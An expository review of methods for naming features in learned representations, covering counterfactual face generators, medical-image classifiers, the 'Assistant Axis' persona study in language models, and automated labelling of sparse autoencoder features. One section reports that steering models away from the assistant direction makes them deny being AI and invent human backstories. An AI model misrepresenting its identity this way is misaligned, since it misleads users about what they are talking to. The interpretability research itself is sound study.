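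Participants preferred to detain the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. The effects were about as large as moving a defendant up 4 and 6 percentiles, respectively, in predicted risk of rearrest. This is evidence that appearance can affect detention decisions, though the participants weren't judges and had nothing at stake.

Whether the network itself uses grooming is a separate question that would be easier to answer. The researchers could take the faces whose grooming they deliberately changed in this experiment and check whether the network's predicted risk changes as expected. The main article doesn't report this test, but it does show the reverse, that faces made to differ in predicted risk tend to look differently groomed.

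### Changing one attribute at a time

Ludwig and Mullainathan's pairs simultaneously change everything that raises the risk, so they had to remove one label before they could find another. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, a method that tries to separate the attributes from the start. It trains a generator together with the classifier it is meant to explain, and penalises the generator if the classifier's output on a rebuilt image differs from its output on the original. A program then changes one coordinate of the generator's internal representation at a time, in each direction, and measures how much the classifier's output changes. It keeps the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images that this coordinate explains, and repeats the search on the rest.

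Each attribute is thus a single coordinate that is changed in the same way in every image, though the change may not look the same in each. To test whether it does, the researchers showed people two animations of one attribute and asked which of two further animations showed the same one. People were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. Other participants described attributes of faces, cats and dogs in one to four words. All of them used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of a classifier of perceived age, and every attribute but one had at least one word that everybody used.

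That agreement is much higher than the 40% for "well-groomed". Showing one change at a time probably helped, but glasses are also easier to recognise and name than whatever makes a judge detain somebody.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to medical images, where naming a change takes expertise. It covered eight prediction tasks with photographs of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and machine-learning engineers described each attribute and discussed why it might help the classifier.

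Many labels matched known medical signs. A classifier for cataracts responded to the spoke-shaped opacities that doctors look for, and one for smoking responded to widened veins in the retina. Other labels revealed problems in the data. Thicker eyeliner was one attribute for a classifier that predicts low haemoglobin from a photograph of the eye. The same attribute raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The panel concluded that the classifier was probably using make-up as a clue to sex and age.

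This case shows the value of asking why an attribute helps the classifier as well as what it is. "Eyeliner" is a correct label, but someone who assumed every attribute was a medical sign might have described it as a darkening of the eyelid. Another attribute, a pale ring around the cornea, is a sign of age. Blood sugar tends to rise with age, yet the classifier associated the ring with lower blood sugar. The panel attributed this to the source of the photographs, a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

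Lang and colleagues' study is a weaker test of labels than Ludwig and Mullainathan's. The panel reached its descriptions through discussion, so the study did not measure how often experts would agree independently, and nobody rated real images for the new labels. The paper is inconsistent about one label. The results section associates abnormal X-rays with over-exposed, darker images, while the abstract and discussion associate them with under-exposure. Lang and colleagues also report that the experts could see some attributes changing in the animations but could not describe them clearly.

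### What the generator leaves out or changes by accident

People can only name differences that the generator can render. *Explaining in Style* measured the severity of this limitation by training generators with and without guidance from the classifier, then counting how often changing at most ten attributes could reverse the classifier's decision.

| Classifier | Without guidance | With guidance |
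|---|---|---|
| Perceived age (faces) | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender (faces) | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Without guidance, the retina generator produced only healthy retinas, so its images could not have revealed the signs of disease. Ludwig and Mullainathan built their generator as a model of mug shots in general, apparently without such guidance, so some of the network's unnamed signal may be missing from the generated pairs. The results for faces suggest that the lack of guidance may not matter much, but age and gender are more obvious in a face than the signs of detention risk.

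A generator can also change features that don't matter to the prediction. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, describes the mug-shot procedure as altering only the features that do matter. Ludwig and Mullainathan claim only that the two faces are as similar as possible apart from their risk. A generator learns which features go together in its training photographs. If well-groomed defendants also tended to be better lit, a step that tidied a defendant's hair might also brighten the picture, and people might then name the lighting.

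Rating real photographs doesn't fully protect against this mistake. The generator would have learned the link between grooming and lighting from real photographs, so ratings of lighting would also correlate with predicted risk, and the wrong label would pass the check.

Medical researchers have seen such side effects. *TACE* (2024), which proposes a different generator for images of tumours, criticises StylEx for often changing the shape of the organ. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that generated tissue can contain artefacts or break biological rules, and recommends that experts review it. Newer generators make more convincing images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, eye specialists could hardly tell the generated scans from real ones. But even a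 perfectly realistic face can contain accidental changes from the original that the classifier ignores.

Doing without a generator avoids this source of error. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) finds the pixels that drive a classifier's decision in similar real images and partly transfers their values to the image being explained. This method seems best suited to local signs, such as a lesion. It would be harder to apply to face width or to age, which Ludwig and Mullainathan found involves almost every part of the picture.

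The test can also be run in reverse, using the generator to make images from a proposed label. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for neurons in the monkey visual system. A language model turns each proposed label into 15 descriptions of varied scenes that fit it, an image generator draws them, and a model of the neuron predicts how strongly the neuron would respond. Because the scenes vary in everything except the labelled property, another property that often occurs with it is less likely to appear in all of them. For mug shots, the same test could produce images of tidy men with beards and scruffy men without them, and the network's predictions for those faces would help to decide between "well-groomed" and "clean-shaven".

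## Naming the main axes of a language model's personas

Ludwig and Mullainathan had one group of people name a feature and another group test the name. Lu and colleagues, whose Assistant Axis was an earlier example of a principal component, named their axes themselves. They wanted to know what changes inside a chatbot when it plays different characters, and where its usual manner fits among them. Their extreme examples were roles, such as "ghost" and "consultant", each representing up to 1,200 responses from a language model.

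### One average per role

The study covers three models with openly available weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles with help from another model, Claude Sonnet 4. The roles include editor, jester, hive and egregore (a kind of group mind). Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role, which are instructions that a chatbot receives before the conversation starts, in this case telling it to act as the character.

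Every role answered the same 240 questions, which were meant to bring out differences in character. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. Five prompts and 240 questions give 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 per model.

A language model then graded how fully each response took on the role. In a full performance, the model playing the role didn't mention being an AI, while in a partial one it still identified as an AI but showed some attributes of the role. The researchers computed role vectors by averaging the middle layer's activations over all response tokens, separately for full and partial performances. They then subtracted the mean of these vectors and ran PCA.

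Some roles therefore entered the PCA twice, for example as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". Llama had 377 vectors and Qwen had 463, so at least 102 roles appeared twice for Llama and at least 188 for Qwen. The two vectors for a role differ in how far the model still presented itself as an AI. This is close to the meaning later given to the first component, so some of that component may come from these pairs.

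It took four components to explain 70% of the variance among the role vectors for Gemma, eight for Qwen and 19 for Llama. The role vectors are averages, and averaging over 1,200 responses removes most of the variation between questions. In 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. The first component is the main difference between the role averages, but much else besides persona varies in an ordinary conversation.

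### Reading the role names

To name a component, the researchers computed its cosine similarity with every role vector and read the roles at both ends. The paper describes the naming as manual in one place and as assisted by a language model in another. Part of the result is below, with the researchers' own question marks.

| Component | Model | Five roles at one end | Five roles at the other end | Label |
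|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Llama | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant | role-playing ↔ assistant-like |
| Second | Llama | avatar, egregore, swarm, hive, synthesizer | teenager, amateur, fool, comedian, procrastinator | collective ↔ individual |
| Third | Llama | idealist, survivor, blogger, evangelist, altruist | robot, mathematician, virus, examiner, void | passionate ↔ robotic? |
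| Third | Qwen | caregiver, counselor, empath, idealist, healer | hacker, spy, saboteur, smuggler, robot | empathetic ↔ blunt? |
| Third | Gemma | archaeologist, collector, composer, philosopher, naturalist | teacher, tutor, instructor, teenager, assistant | solitary ↔ relational? |

The question marks are warranted because spies and smugglers aren't usually thought of as blunt, and "caring ↔ criminal" would fit Qwen's third component at least as well.

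The BERT annotators read whole sentences, but here a reader compares the ordinary meanings of ten persona names, such as "hermit" and "reviewer", without seeing what the model wrote in those roles. This makes a pattern easy to see, but it may reflect the reader's idea of a hermit instead of how the model represents one. The study also didn't measure whether outsiders would choose the same labels, or whether they would find equally tidy ones for random directions.

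Gemma's lists show how much a label can depend on a few names. The lists in the paper's main table exactly match those in its appendix for the base version of Gemma, the model before its training as an assistant. For the chatbot, the appendix puts philosopher, simulacrum, virus, purist and avatar at one end of the third component, and mechanic, tutor, procrastinator, fool and instructor at the other. Few people would label those ends "solitary" and "relational". One set of lists probably has the wrong heading.

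The two versions' first three components are similar, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, but on each component the versions share only three of the ten most extreme roles. Five names per end are a noisy summary of an axis, since a small rotation can replace most of them.

### Why the labels weaken

Lu and colleagues measured how similar the components were across models. For each model, they listed every role's cosine similarity with a component, then correlated the lists. They repeated the whole procedure with 240 character traits, such as "calm" and "flippant", in place of roles.

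| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, first | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Roles, second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Roles, third | 0.56 | close to 0 |
| Traits, first | above 0.81 | above 0.81 |
| Traits, second | 0.86 | above 0.70 |
| Traits, third | 0.91 | above 0.72 |

For roles, agreement between the three models falls quickly with rank, and no single label could fit the third component in all of them. For traits, agreement hardly falls, so a low-ranked component isn't necessarily specific to one model.

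Later components are harder to name for two reasons. First, PCA makes each component orthogonal to all earlier ones, so a trait that partly overlaps with the first component can't appear whole in the second or third. Second, components with nearly equal variance are unstable. If u₂ and u₃ both have variance s², every mixture cos θ · u₂ + sin θ · u₃ also has variance s², so changing a few roles in the list could change which mixture PCA returns. A near-zero correlation between two models' third components may therefore mean only that one model's third component resembles the other's fourth.

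Labels for later components are safer when evidence from outside the model can confirm them. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applies PCA to 171 emotion vectors. The first component explains 26.7% of the variance and runs from "optimistic" and "kind" to "terrified". The second explains 13.4% and runs from "playful" and "outraged" to "serene" and "depressed". Psychologists have long described emotions by how pleasant and arousing they are, and the study compares its components with human ratings on those scales. There is no comparable scale for how collective or solitary a role is.

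### What supports the first label

The label "role-playing ↔ assistant-like" rests on more than role names. The PCA used only role vectors, so the model's ordinary manner could serve as a new example. Lu and colleagues had each model answer the same 240 questions as itself and located the average activation on the top ten components:

position = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the default manner's score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores of any role. The default was 0.03 from one end on the first component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the others. A position chosen uniformly at random would be within 0.03 of either end 6% of the time, so this is good evidence for the label, though a single point is not conclusive.

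The Assistant Axis itself is a contrast vector, the default activation d minus the average r̄ of the fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component u, above 0.71 at the middle layer as noted earlier, stayed above 0.60 at every layer. This agreement is less independent than it seems, because

cos(d − r̄, u) = u · (d − r̄) / (‖d − r̄‖ ‖u‖)

and the top of the fraction measures how far the default lies from the average role along the first component. The high cosine partly restates that the default is near the end. What it adds is a proportion. A cosine of 0.71 means that the first component accounts for 0.71², or half, of the squared distance between the default and the average role. The other half lies in directions that the first component misses.

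The label did not fit a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3. Its first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default persona did not lie at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone repeating the work use the contrast vector. This is sensible, but it changes the method, because researchers name a contrast vector before they look at any examples.

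Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, checked the label without using role names. They recomputed the contrast vector for Qwen 3 32B from 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published vector. They then applied the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a direction makes the model more likely to say. In 26 of 31 languages, the word that best matched the assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies". The words at the other end were mostly Chinese literary terms.

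This fits "assistant-like" and "practical advice ↔ literary writing" equally well. The scores that Lu and colleagues recorded in simulated conversations also fit both names. Help with coding kept the models near the assistant end, while talk about emotional troubles or the model's own nature moved them away from it.

Other languages provide a harder test. If the score measured only how assistant-like a model is being, its default replies should score about the same in every language. Yoo and colleagues compared each language's default with a threshold that Lu and colleagues had set for normal assistant behaviour in English. The English default scored above the threshold, and the defaults in all 30 other languages scored below it. Languages with less web text tended to have lower default scores (a rank correlation of 0.83). Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model is closer to role-play in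 those languages, but the English axis may also pick up something about English. Contrast vectors computed separately in each language had cosine similarities with the English one ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, so a label that fits in English may not fit in other languages.

### Steering along the axis

Steering tests the stronger claim that the model's behaviour depends on the axis. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles from near the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models usually accepted these roles while still calling themselves AI. The researchers paired each role with four system prompts and five questions, such as "Who are you?", for a total of 1,000 combinations. They steered with the contrast vector at a middle layer and used a language model to classify whose perspective each response came from.

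Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to abandon their AI identity. When Qwen played an economist and had to explain where it came from, it normally named Alibaba, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen mostly invented human lives, Gemma tended towards nonhuman characters, and Llama produced both about equally often. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests that assigned them a role.

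Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose. Gemma, playing a judge, described itself as forged in the fires of the "Legal Forge". If the far end of the axis meant "plays its assigned role fully", Gemma should have sounded more like a judge. "Literary" or "theatrical" would have been a better label for predicting this effect.

The label also fits base models poorly, because they have not yet been trained to be assistants. The researchers steered the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 with contrast vectors from the corresponding chatbots and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The direction therefore seems to have favoured helpful professionals before the models were trained as assistants.

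These effects are too specific to dismiss, but the experiment compared steering only with no steering. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) shows why random directions make a better comparison. It tested whether steering with role vectors released by Lu and colleagues made models less inclined to agree with a user's opinion. In Gemma, the "skeptic", "judge" and "devil's advocate" vectors reduced agreement by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations more than ten random vectors of the same length did. In Qwen, the margin was only 1.0 to 1.7, because random vectors also reduced agreement considerably. Steering in a random direction seems unlikely to give an economist a birthplace, but some of the change in Qwen's behaviour could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

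Kelkar and colleagues also found that a role's name is an incomplete guide to its effect. Steering towards "peacekeeper" and other agreeable roles didn't reliably increase agreement. Steering towards "contrarian" reduced agreement in Gemma, but in Qwen the researchers had to steer away from it to get the same result. Labelling an axis from its role names assumes that those names describe what the vectors do.

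Averages can hide similar reversals. The informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a steering vector for opinions on gun rights. The vector's average effect rose smoothly with steering strength, but many individual examples moved the opposite way. The rates Lu and colleagues report are also averages, taken over 50 roles.

### The list decides which axis comes first

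In its summary of the research, Anthropic suggests that the similarity across three models reflects something general about how language models organise characters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about what counts as an individual in a language model, describes persona space as structured mainly by the Assistant Axis. But all three models played the same roles, and PCA ranks directions by how much the chosen examples differ along them, so both the similarity and the axis's prominence may partly reflect the choice of roles.

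Suppose a share p of the roles belongs to one group, the rest belong to another, and the two group averages are a distance d apart. The difference between the groups then contributes

p(1 − p)d²

to the variance. If half the roles are fantastical and half are professional, this is 0.25d². If only 5% are fantastical, it is 0.0475d², less than a fifth as much. Whoever writes the list can move an axis up or down the ranking without changing anything in the model. Claude, itself an assistant, helped to write this one, and it contains many close relatives of the assistant's own job, such as analyst, evaluator, examiner and reviewer.

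Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *The Granularity Axis* how much the first component depends on the list of roles. They kept the 240 questions but used 75 social roles at five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to institutions and nations, represented by figures such as the president of the World Bank. The first component then ran from small to large social scale. In Qwen 3 32B, which Lu and colleagues had also used, this component explained 46% of the variance among the roles and had a cosine similarity of 0.981 with a contrast vector for social scale. The default assistant was near the middle level. In two smaller models, the cosine similarity between the social-scale and assistant contrast vectors was only 0.23 and 0.35.

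In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) used shorter lists of personas. For a set of eight deceptive personas, seven honest ones and a default assistant, the first component separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones. For a set of flatterers and critics, it separated the flatterers from the critics. They leave open whether such clusters are distinct states of the model or result from how they built the axis.

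Lu and colleagues' list was much broader than either of these and wasn't designed around one contrast, so their first component is more informative. In a five-week project, Demir described each role by its SAE features in the newer Gemma 3 27B and again found assistant-like roles at one end of the first component. The difference between the assistant and the average role therefore looks robust, but whether it is the main axis of all personas depends on which personas the list contains.

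### Features of the activations or of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have raised a more basic objection to methods like PCA. The model may not use the structure that these methods find in its activations. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and processes them separately. If x and y happen to lie on a curve in all the data, the activations will trace that curve too. Somebody who studies the activations will find the curve and may conclude that the network uses it, when it only reflects the data.

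Suppose ten neurons jointly approximate x², and the next layer uses only the weighted sum of their activations that gives the answer. The activations vary in many directions, and PCA can't identify which one the next layer uses. Other directions may still look meaningful from their top examples, because they all relate to the same calculation.

The worry applies to role vectors, which are averages over text that the model wrote. A bard's text contains verse and a consultant's contains recommendations, and activations would reflect that difference even if the model had no general notion of being in character. Lu and colleagues passed the Gemma chatbot's responses through base Gemma, found nearly the same components, and concluded that the axes probably come from the original training text. But the components would also match if they mostly described the responses, since both models read the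 same ones.

Steering answers part of the objection, because moving along the axis changes the output, so later layers don't ignore it completely. But an axis can also have this effect because it overlaps with directions that the model uses. If v = 0.7a + 0.7b, where the model uses a for "I am an AI" and b for a plain style, then steering along v changes both, and v looks like a single trait. There is a hint of this problem in the study, where steering with the first component had much the same effects as steering with the contrast vector, although a cosine of 0.71 means that the two directions are 45 degrees apart. Since steering along a broad range of directions can have similar effects, it can't show that the model uses this particular one.

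Holding the text fixed controls for differences in wording more directly. Qin and colleagues had two models read identical responses after different role prompts and rebuilt the social-scale axis from those activations. Roles still fell in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 between score and level. In a related experiment that controlled for emotion and formality, social scale explained 94% and 74% of the variance at the role prompt, but only 4% and 15% while the models read fixed text. The models therefore carry information about the role beyond the words they write, but some of it is faint. The same test on the Assistant Axis would show how much of that axis is literary style.

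Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, tested whether the model's own processing moves it along such an axis. They built a contrast vector for the small model Gemma 3 4B by contrasting its default manner with four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They then steered with individual SAE features at one layer and measured the shift along the axis at later layers. A feature that points partly along the axis will shift the score by addition alone, so they estimated this effect from randomly chosen features and subtracted it. A shift remained for eleven features linked to narrative writing. Raising such a feature moved the model towards role-play, and suppressing it returned the model to the assistant persona.

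Two of these features suggest a different label. One was active in 7.7% of ordinary assistant responses but in more than 90% of responses by each persona, and in every story a user requested. The other was active in nearly all responses by the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45% of the English teacher's. Danilov and colleagues interpret the pair as part of a switch between speaking as a character and describing one from outside. The label "immersed ↔ detached" would explain why a consultant scores close to the assistant and a ghost does not, and why strong steering produced theatrical prose. Danilov and colleagues use their own contrast vector only as a measuring scale and do not claim it is the only direction in which the model represents the assistant.

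## Language models as labellers of sparse autoencoder features

Lu and colleagues could label their persona axes by hand because they needed only a few. A sparse autoencoder usually has 16,384 to 262,144 axes, or features, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which also notes that studies that check features by hand typically cover about a hundred. At five minutes per feature, one person would need about 1,400 hours for the smaller number and 22,000 hours, or eleven working years, for the larger. Language models therefore now write most of the labels, and they usually grade them too.

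The practice of labelling with language models dates from 2023, when GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. To score each label, a model predicted the neuron's value on every token from the label alone. Feldhus and Kopf recount that only about 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues later found labels from this project unreliable.

### From top texts to a score

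*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to train SAEs with less overlap between features, includes the full instructions for a typical labelling pipeline. One example feature is most active on the words "round" and "circular", in texts about a round bowl, a mosquito bite and craters on the Moon. A language model receives 15 such texts, with the activating words marked and their activation strengths given. It is told to write a label of at most 30 words that is neither too specific nor too broad. For this feature, the label is about words for round or circular shapes. A judge model then receives the label, but not the texts used to write it, and picks which of 15 new texts should activate the feature.

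One of the new texts mentions the eleventh round of a racing season. The label excludes that text, but a feature that responds to the word "round" in any sense might fire on it.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use 20 new texts per label, 10 that activate the axis and 10 that don't. Suppose the judge expects the feature for round shapes to fire on nine of them:

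| | Judge expects it to fire | Judge expects silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 active texts | 8 | 2 |
| 10 silent texts | 1 | 9 |

The score is the share of correct predictions, (8 + 9) / 20 = 0.85, and guessing would give 0.5. With a broader label, "shapes", the judge might pick all ten active texts but also three silent ones about squares and triangles. The score would also be 0.85, from (10 + 7) / 20, although the first label misses cases and the second covers too much.

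Twenty texts are also too few to measure one label precisely. By a standard formula, 17 correct out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from 64% to 95%. Averages over many labels are more reliable. Korznikov and colleagues tested 100 neurons from a small language model they had designed to have only eight active neurons per layer at a time. The average score was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

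The even split between active and silent texts makes a label look more precise than it would be in use. Suppose the feature is active in one text in 1,000 and the judge has the same error rates on 100,000 texts. It would pick 80 of the 100 active texts, but also 9,990 of the 99,900 silent ones, so fewer than 1% of its picks would be right. The false alarm rate of one in ten is a rough estimate, but even a rate of one in a hundred would leave more than 90% of the picks wrong.

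### People and models on the same task

Jin and colleagues gave three people almost the same instructions as the models. Each person used the top texts to write labels for 30 features and made 450 predictions about new texts. Their predictions matched those of the judge model, GPT-5-mini, 97.3% of the time on average, and at least 96.7% of the time for each person.

The features' scores agreed less well. Scores based on people's predictions and scores based on the model's had an average correlation of 0.74, with a range of 0.63 to 0.86. The correlation can be lower despite the closer agreement elsewhere because the features' scores differed little. They averaged about 0.92 for these SAEs, and changing one prediction out of 15 moves a feature's score by almost 0.07. GPT-5-mini is therefore a good substitute for these annotators for estimating average scores, but a less good one for ranking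 individual features. The comparison also measures whether the model and the annotators agree, not whether they are correct.

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) tested whether specialists could use labels that a model had written. They trained SAEs on the activations that a medical search engine uses to match questions with passages. A language model labelled each feature from the five passages and five questions that activated it most, plus two passages that didn't activate it. Five medical experts then read the labels of 30 features and rated, on a four-point scale, whether each feature would be active on a given passage. The feature was active in half of the cases.

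The experts' average ratings classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, with three misses and no false alarms. The AUROC was 0.92, so a randomly chosen active passage had a 92% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen silent one. With so few passages, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

Bouchacourt and Brison also chose favourable features, drawing the 30 at random from the 60 that had scored as most interpretable. The SAE in their main tests has 3,072 features. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.81 with whether the feature was active. When a language model made the predictions for a broader set of features, the correlation was 0.44 on the collection used for training and 0.23 to 0.33 on five others. The experts' results show that people can use good machine-written labels, but not how many of the labels are good. The comparison also doesn't show that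 the experts were better than the model, because they judged easier features and averaging five ratings cancels some individual errors.

Their automated tests also suggest that a simple label may be enough. A list of the words most distinctive of a feature's top texts gave a correlation of 0.439, almost the same as the written label's, while the top texts themselves gave only 0.308. Gu and colleagues found the opposite for images, where their judge did better with the examples than with a label. The medical passages are long and the model reading them was small, so it may have had trouble finding what they had in common.

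### Features that miss what they seem to encode

Like top examples, the texts used to score a label rarely include ones that fit the label but don't activate the feature, so a label can score well even if the feature fails to activate on most of what the label describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) looks for these missed cases.

They collect 15 snippets that activate a feature, ten from the top and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes ten new texts like them. If the snippets are about watermelons, for example, a new text might describe a watermelon-eating contest. The sensitivity is then

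sensitivity = (new texts that activate the feature) / 10

No label is involved, so a badly worded label can't cause a low result. In early trials, adding machine-written labels to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main test covered 2,061 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. Labels for 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9.

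| Sensitivity | Features with label scores of at least 0.9 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |

Eight features with scores above 0.9 did not fire on any of the new texts. Five of these are clear cases, but Tian and colleagues caution that the other three may not have fired because the generated texts begin with the words that should activate the feature. A feature may need some preceding text before it fires.

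Most well-labelled features are therefore sensitive by this measure. With only ten texts, a feature whose true sensitivity is 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored that low by chance, but chance can't plausibly explain a score of zero.

The quality of the generated texts also matters, so people compared them blind with the originals. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples. At least one rater was a co-author, but the comparison is still good evidence that most of the failures were due to the features rather than the quality of the texts.

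Tian and colleagues tested only features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their own shortened snippets. This excluded 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, which have about a million features. Rare features and those that depend on long contexts may be better or worse than the ones tested.

Low sensitivity is a foreseeable result of how SAEs learn. Suppose the activation for a text about algebra combines a "mathematics" direction at strength 3 with an "algebra" direction at strength 4, and the two directions are at right angles. Two separate features would add 3 + 4 = 7 to the penalty on feature strengths. A single feature pointing along their sum can reconstruct the same activation and add only √(3² + 4²) = 5. Training favours the lower penalty, so the mathematics feature does not activate on the algebra text. Researchers call this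 feature absorption. Jin and colleagues show that limiting the number of active features also favours the combined feature, because it replaces two features with one.

The mathematics feature's top texts would not reveal this gap. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million, which may be because a larger dictionary has more room for specific features. The gaps matter most when somebody uses a feature as a detector. A feature labelled "harmful requests" could have a nearly perfect label score and still miss a whole class of harmful requests.

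### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Labels based only on the texts that most activate a feature also leave out how it affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active in text about competition in business and finance, such as on the word "bidding". Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write "war". A person who saw only the top texts might label the feature "business competition", and one who saw only the promoted words might label it "war". Together, the texts and words suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war".

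Gur-Arieh and colleagues find the promoted words in two ways. The cheaper is to treat the feature's direction v as though it were the model's final activation and compute

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step and W is the matrix that turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest entries of w are the words that the feature directly promotes. The other way is to amplify the feature while the model reads 32 random snippets and record which tokens' scores change most. In either case, a language model writes a label from the resulting list. Both need at least a hundred times less computation than finding top texts for every neuron in a small model.

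They compared the labels on two tests. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that fit the label and five that didn't, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature and two random ones while the model wrote short texts. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts fitted the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. These are the results for SAE features from one kind of layer in Llama 3.1 8B:

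| Evidence behind the label | Passed input test | Passed output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top texts | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| Words from the direction itself | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Words from amplifying the feature | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| All three sources, one label | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| All three labels joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% |

Top texts are clearly the best single source for what activates a feature. Their disadvantage on the output test is small here, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found larger ones elsewhere, and top texts were slightly ahead for one set of GPT-2 features. The more consistent finding is that combining sources helps. For the features in the table, no method passed the output test much more than half the time. Labels did better for features from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, where the best pass rates were around two-thirds.

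The researchers also compared labels by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. For 41% of the features, the label from top texts and the label from promoted words meant much the same. For 23%, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together, such as "bidding" and "war". For another 23%, the promoted words expressed a broader version of the same idea. For the remaining 13%, the two labels had no clear connection.

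Three graduate students tried the output test on 100 features, and the judge model recognised the features' effects better than they did. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that people struggle to notice subtle changes across many short texts. On the input side, by contrast, Jin and colleagues' annotators and GPT-5-mini made nearly the same predictions.

Promoted words can also help with "dead" features, which have no top texts because nothing in the probe dataset activates them. Using prompts based on the promoted and suppressed words, the researchers activated 62% of the dead features they tried in one kind of layer and 9% in another. So a feature can look dead only because the dataset lacks text that activates it. But they tried some 1,600 prompts per feature, and most successes came from a single token after the marker that opens a text. Such an input is unusual, so a response to it is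 weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary writing.

### Agents that test and revise their labels

A labelling model normally makes one attempt at a label. An agent can instead propose a label, write new texts to test it, steer the model, and revise the label. Parkhamchuk and Payne built such an agent after checking labels from Delphi, a widely used labelling program. Of the first 50 labels for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 19 failed at least one of the pair's criteria. Seven described the feature's scope badly, seven did not reflect that the feature was mainly about the model's next word, three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong. One wrong label was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

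Their agent's most useful tool generated texts to challenge the current label. For a feature that seemed to be about video, the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The feature didn't activate, which suggested that its real topic was recorded evidence. The agent could also generate pairs of texts that differed only in the proposed property, or look for borderline cases that would refute the label.

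On 27 features, the agent's labels nevertheless scored slightly lower than Delphi's one-shot labels, and labels written by human experts scored far lower.

| Labels from | Predicting active texts | Predicting active words | Average with a third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

The experts had searched for exceptions and tried steering, and their labels included what they found. One expert label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59% on predicting active texts. Delphi's label, the phrase "so far", scored 97.5%. The judge seems to have had trouble applying the longer label, though the label could also be inaccurate about which phrases usually activate the feature. The same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the machine labels and graded both sets, which may have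 favoured labels in its own style.

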